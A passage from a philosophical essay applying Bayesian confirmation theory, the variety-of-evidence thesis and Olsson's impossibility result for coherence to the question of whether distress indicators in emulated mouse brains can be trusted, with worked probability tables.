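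It is hard to say how common such exceptions are. When Claveau and Grenier allowed evidence to be partly independent, a small increase in the variety of the things tested failed to strengthen confirmation in about 28% of the combinations of values they tried. They don't treat such figures as probabilities, because some combinations may be much more realistic than others. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that Claveau's earlier counterexamples disappear under a more natural measure of partial independence.

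*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) notes that both of the earlier models treat an unreliable instrument as completely uninformative. The mouse model does the same, since its flaw removes all connection between the score and the brain. Gunn and colleagues show that if a milder flaw left some connection, confidence would fall for a while as the flaw became more likely, then climb again once there were enough results to learn from the weakened test.

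Bovens and Hartmann also consider cases where the hypothesis and the theory behind the instrument are linked from the start. They acknowledge the fear that both come from "the same deceitful family", so that one falsehood reinforces the other. They find this fear justified for hypotheses that were already probable, but a linked theory can make a positive result more convincing for improbable ones. In one of their examples, a positive result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.10 to 0.20 with a linked theory and only to 0.16 with an independent one.

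Developers might link F and V in this way if they used one account of how pain works both to build the pain pathway and to choose the indicator. Suppose F stays at 0.3 and V at 0.5, but V has an 80% chance of being true if F is. Without the flaw, three matches now raise F to 0.94, slightly higher than before. But if the developers then refute V, F falls to 0.32 instead of 0.59. The link slightly raises the probability of both claims when the tests succeed, but it also means that refuting one claim lowers the probability of the other much more.

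### Why agreement has no fixed value

It would be convenient to have a score for how well a set of results fits together, with a higher score always meaning a higher chance of truth. Olsson proved that no such score can exist unless it ignores differences that matter. He used the simplest case, in which two independent witnesses tell the same story. Each has a probability r of being completely reliable. Otherwise the witness is guessing, and names the story with the same probability h that it had at the start. The probability of the story after both have told it is

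(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

Compare one story that starts with a probability of 1/6 and another that starts at 1/2.

| | Story that starts at 1/6 | Story that starts at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable | 56% | 69% |
| Each witness has an 80% chance of being reliable | 99.2% | 98.8% |

The second story ends up more probable when the witnesses are poor, and the first when they are good. A measure of coherence depends only on the content of the stories, so it ranks them the same way in both rows and must be wrong in one. One well-known measure divides the probability that all the statements are true together by the product of their separate probabilities. The first story scores 6 and the second 2, which is the wrong order if the witnesses are poor.

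The proof doesn't rule out measures that give all cases of perfect agreement the same score, but those measures can't tell these two stories apart. Bovens and Hartmann reached a similar result by another route and responded by treating some sets of statements as impossible to compare. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) suggests further ways for coherentists to avoid both results. Olsson concludes in his book *Against Coherence* (2005) that people have widely overestimated the value of coherence.

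For emulations, his negative conclusion seems right even if the proof doesn't cover some cleverer measure. Two laboratories could report the same three matches with the same scores, and their results would be equally coherent. If only the first had ruled out the flaw, F would be 0.90 there and 0.50 in the second. Linssen and Koene's battery of mutually consistent tests would therefore need a separate estimate of how likely the tests are to share a fault.

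### What a silent indicator is worth

Most of the time, developers will see no sign of distress in the indicator. When they run an emulated mouse through a maze, for example, they want to know that a calm face means the mouse is comfortable. This is so only if F and V are both true. If V is false, the face may stay calm whatever the mouse feels. If F is false, the mouse may have a kind of distress that no living mouse has, such as a loop of activity in its threat circuits that never changes its expression.

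The relevant probability is therefore that F and V are both true. After three matches, it is 0.87 if the developers can exclude the flaw, 0.39 if they can't, and 0.71 if they can't but a sham has failed to match. Looking at F and V separately can hide how bad the second case is. There, F has a probability of 0.50 and V has a probability of 0.65, so each claim is at least as likely to be true as false, but there is a 61% chance that at least one is false.

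Suppose the maze has a 30% chance of distressing the mouse. If F and V are both true, a calm face reduces that chance to 2%. Otherwise it stays at 30%. If a calm face is equally likely whether or not F and V are both true, the chance of distress given a calm face is about 6% when the developers can exclude the flaw, 19% when they can't, and 10% after the sham has failed to match. Someone who gives such programs only a 50% chance of being able to feel should halve these figures.

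The results depend heavily on how likely the developers thought the flaw was before they ran any checks. The table varies this prior and leaves everything else unchanged. Each entry is the probability that F and V are both true.

| Prior chance of the flaw | After three matches | If a sham then fails to match | If a sham then matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
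| 20% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Before running a sham, developers who disagree about how likely the flaw is could look at the same three matches and put the joint probability anywhere from 0.23 to 0.82. If a sham then fails to match, the range narrows to between 0.49 and 0.86, with the largest increase for the pessimists, who started with a 50% probability of the flaw. More matches would not help them, since their joint probability would be only 0.19 after ten. It would reach 0.76 if they stopped at three matches and ran two shams that both failed to match, provided the shams were scrambled so differently that one would be likely to reveal the flaw even if the other missed it.
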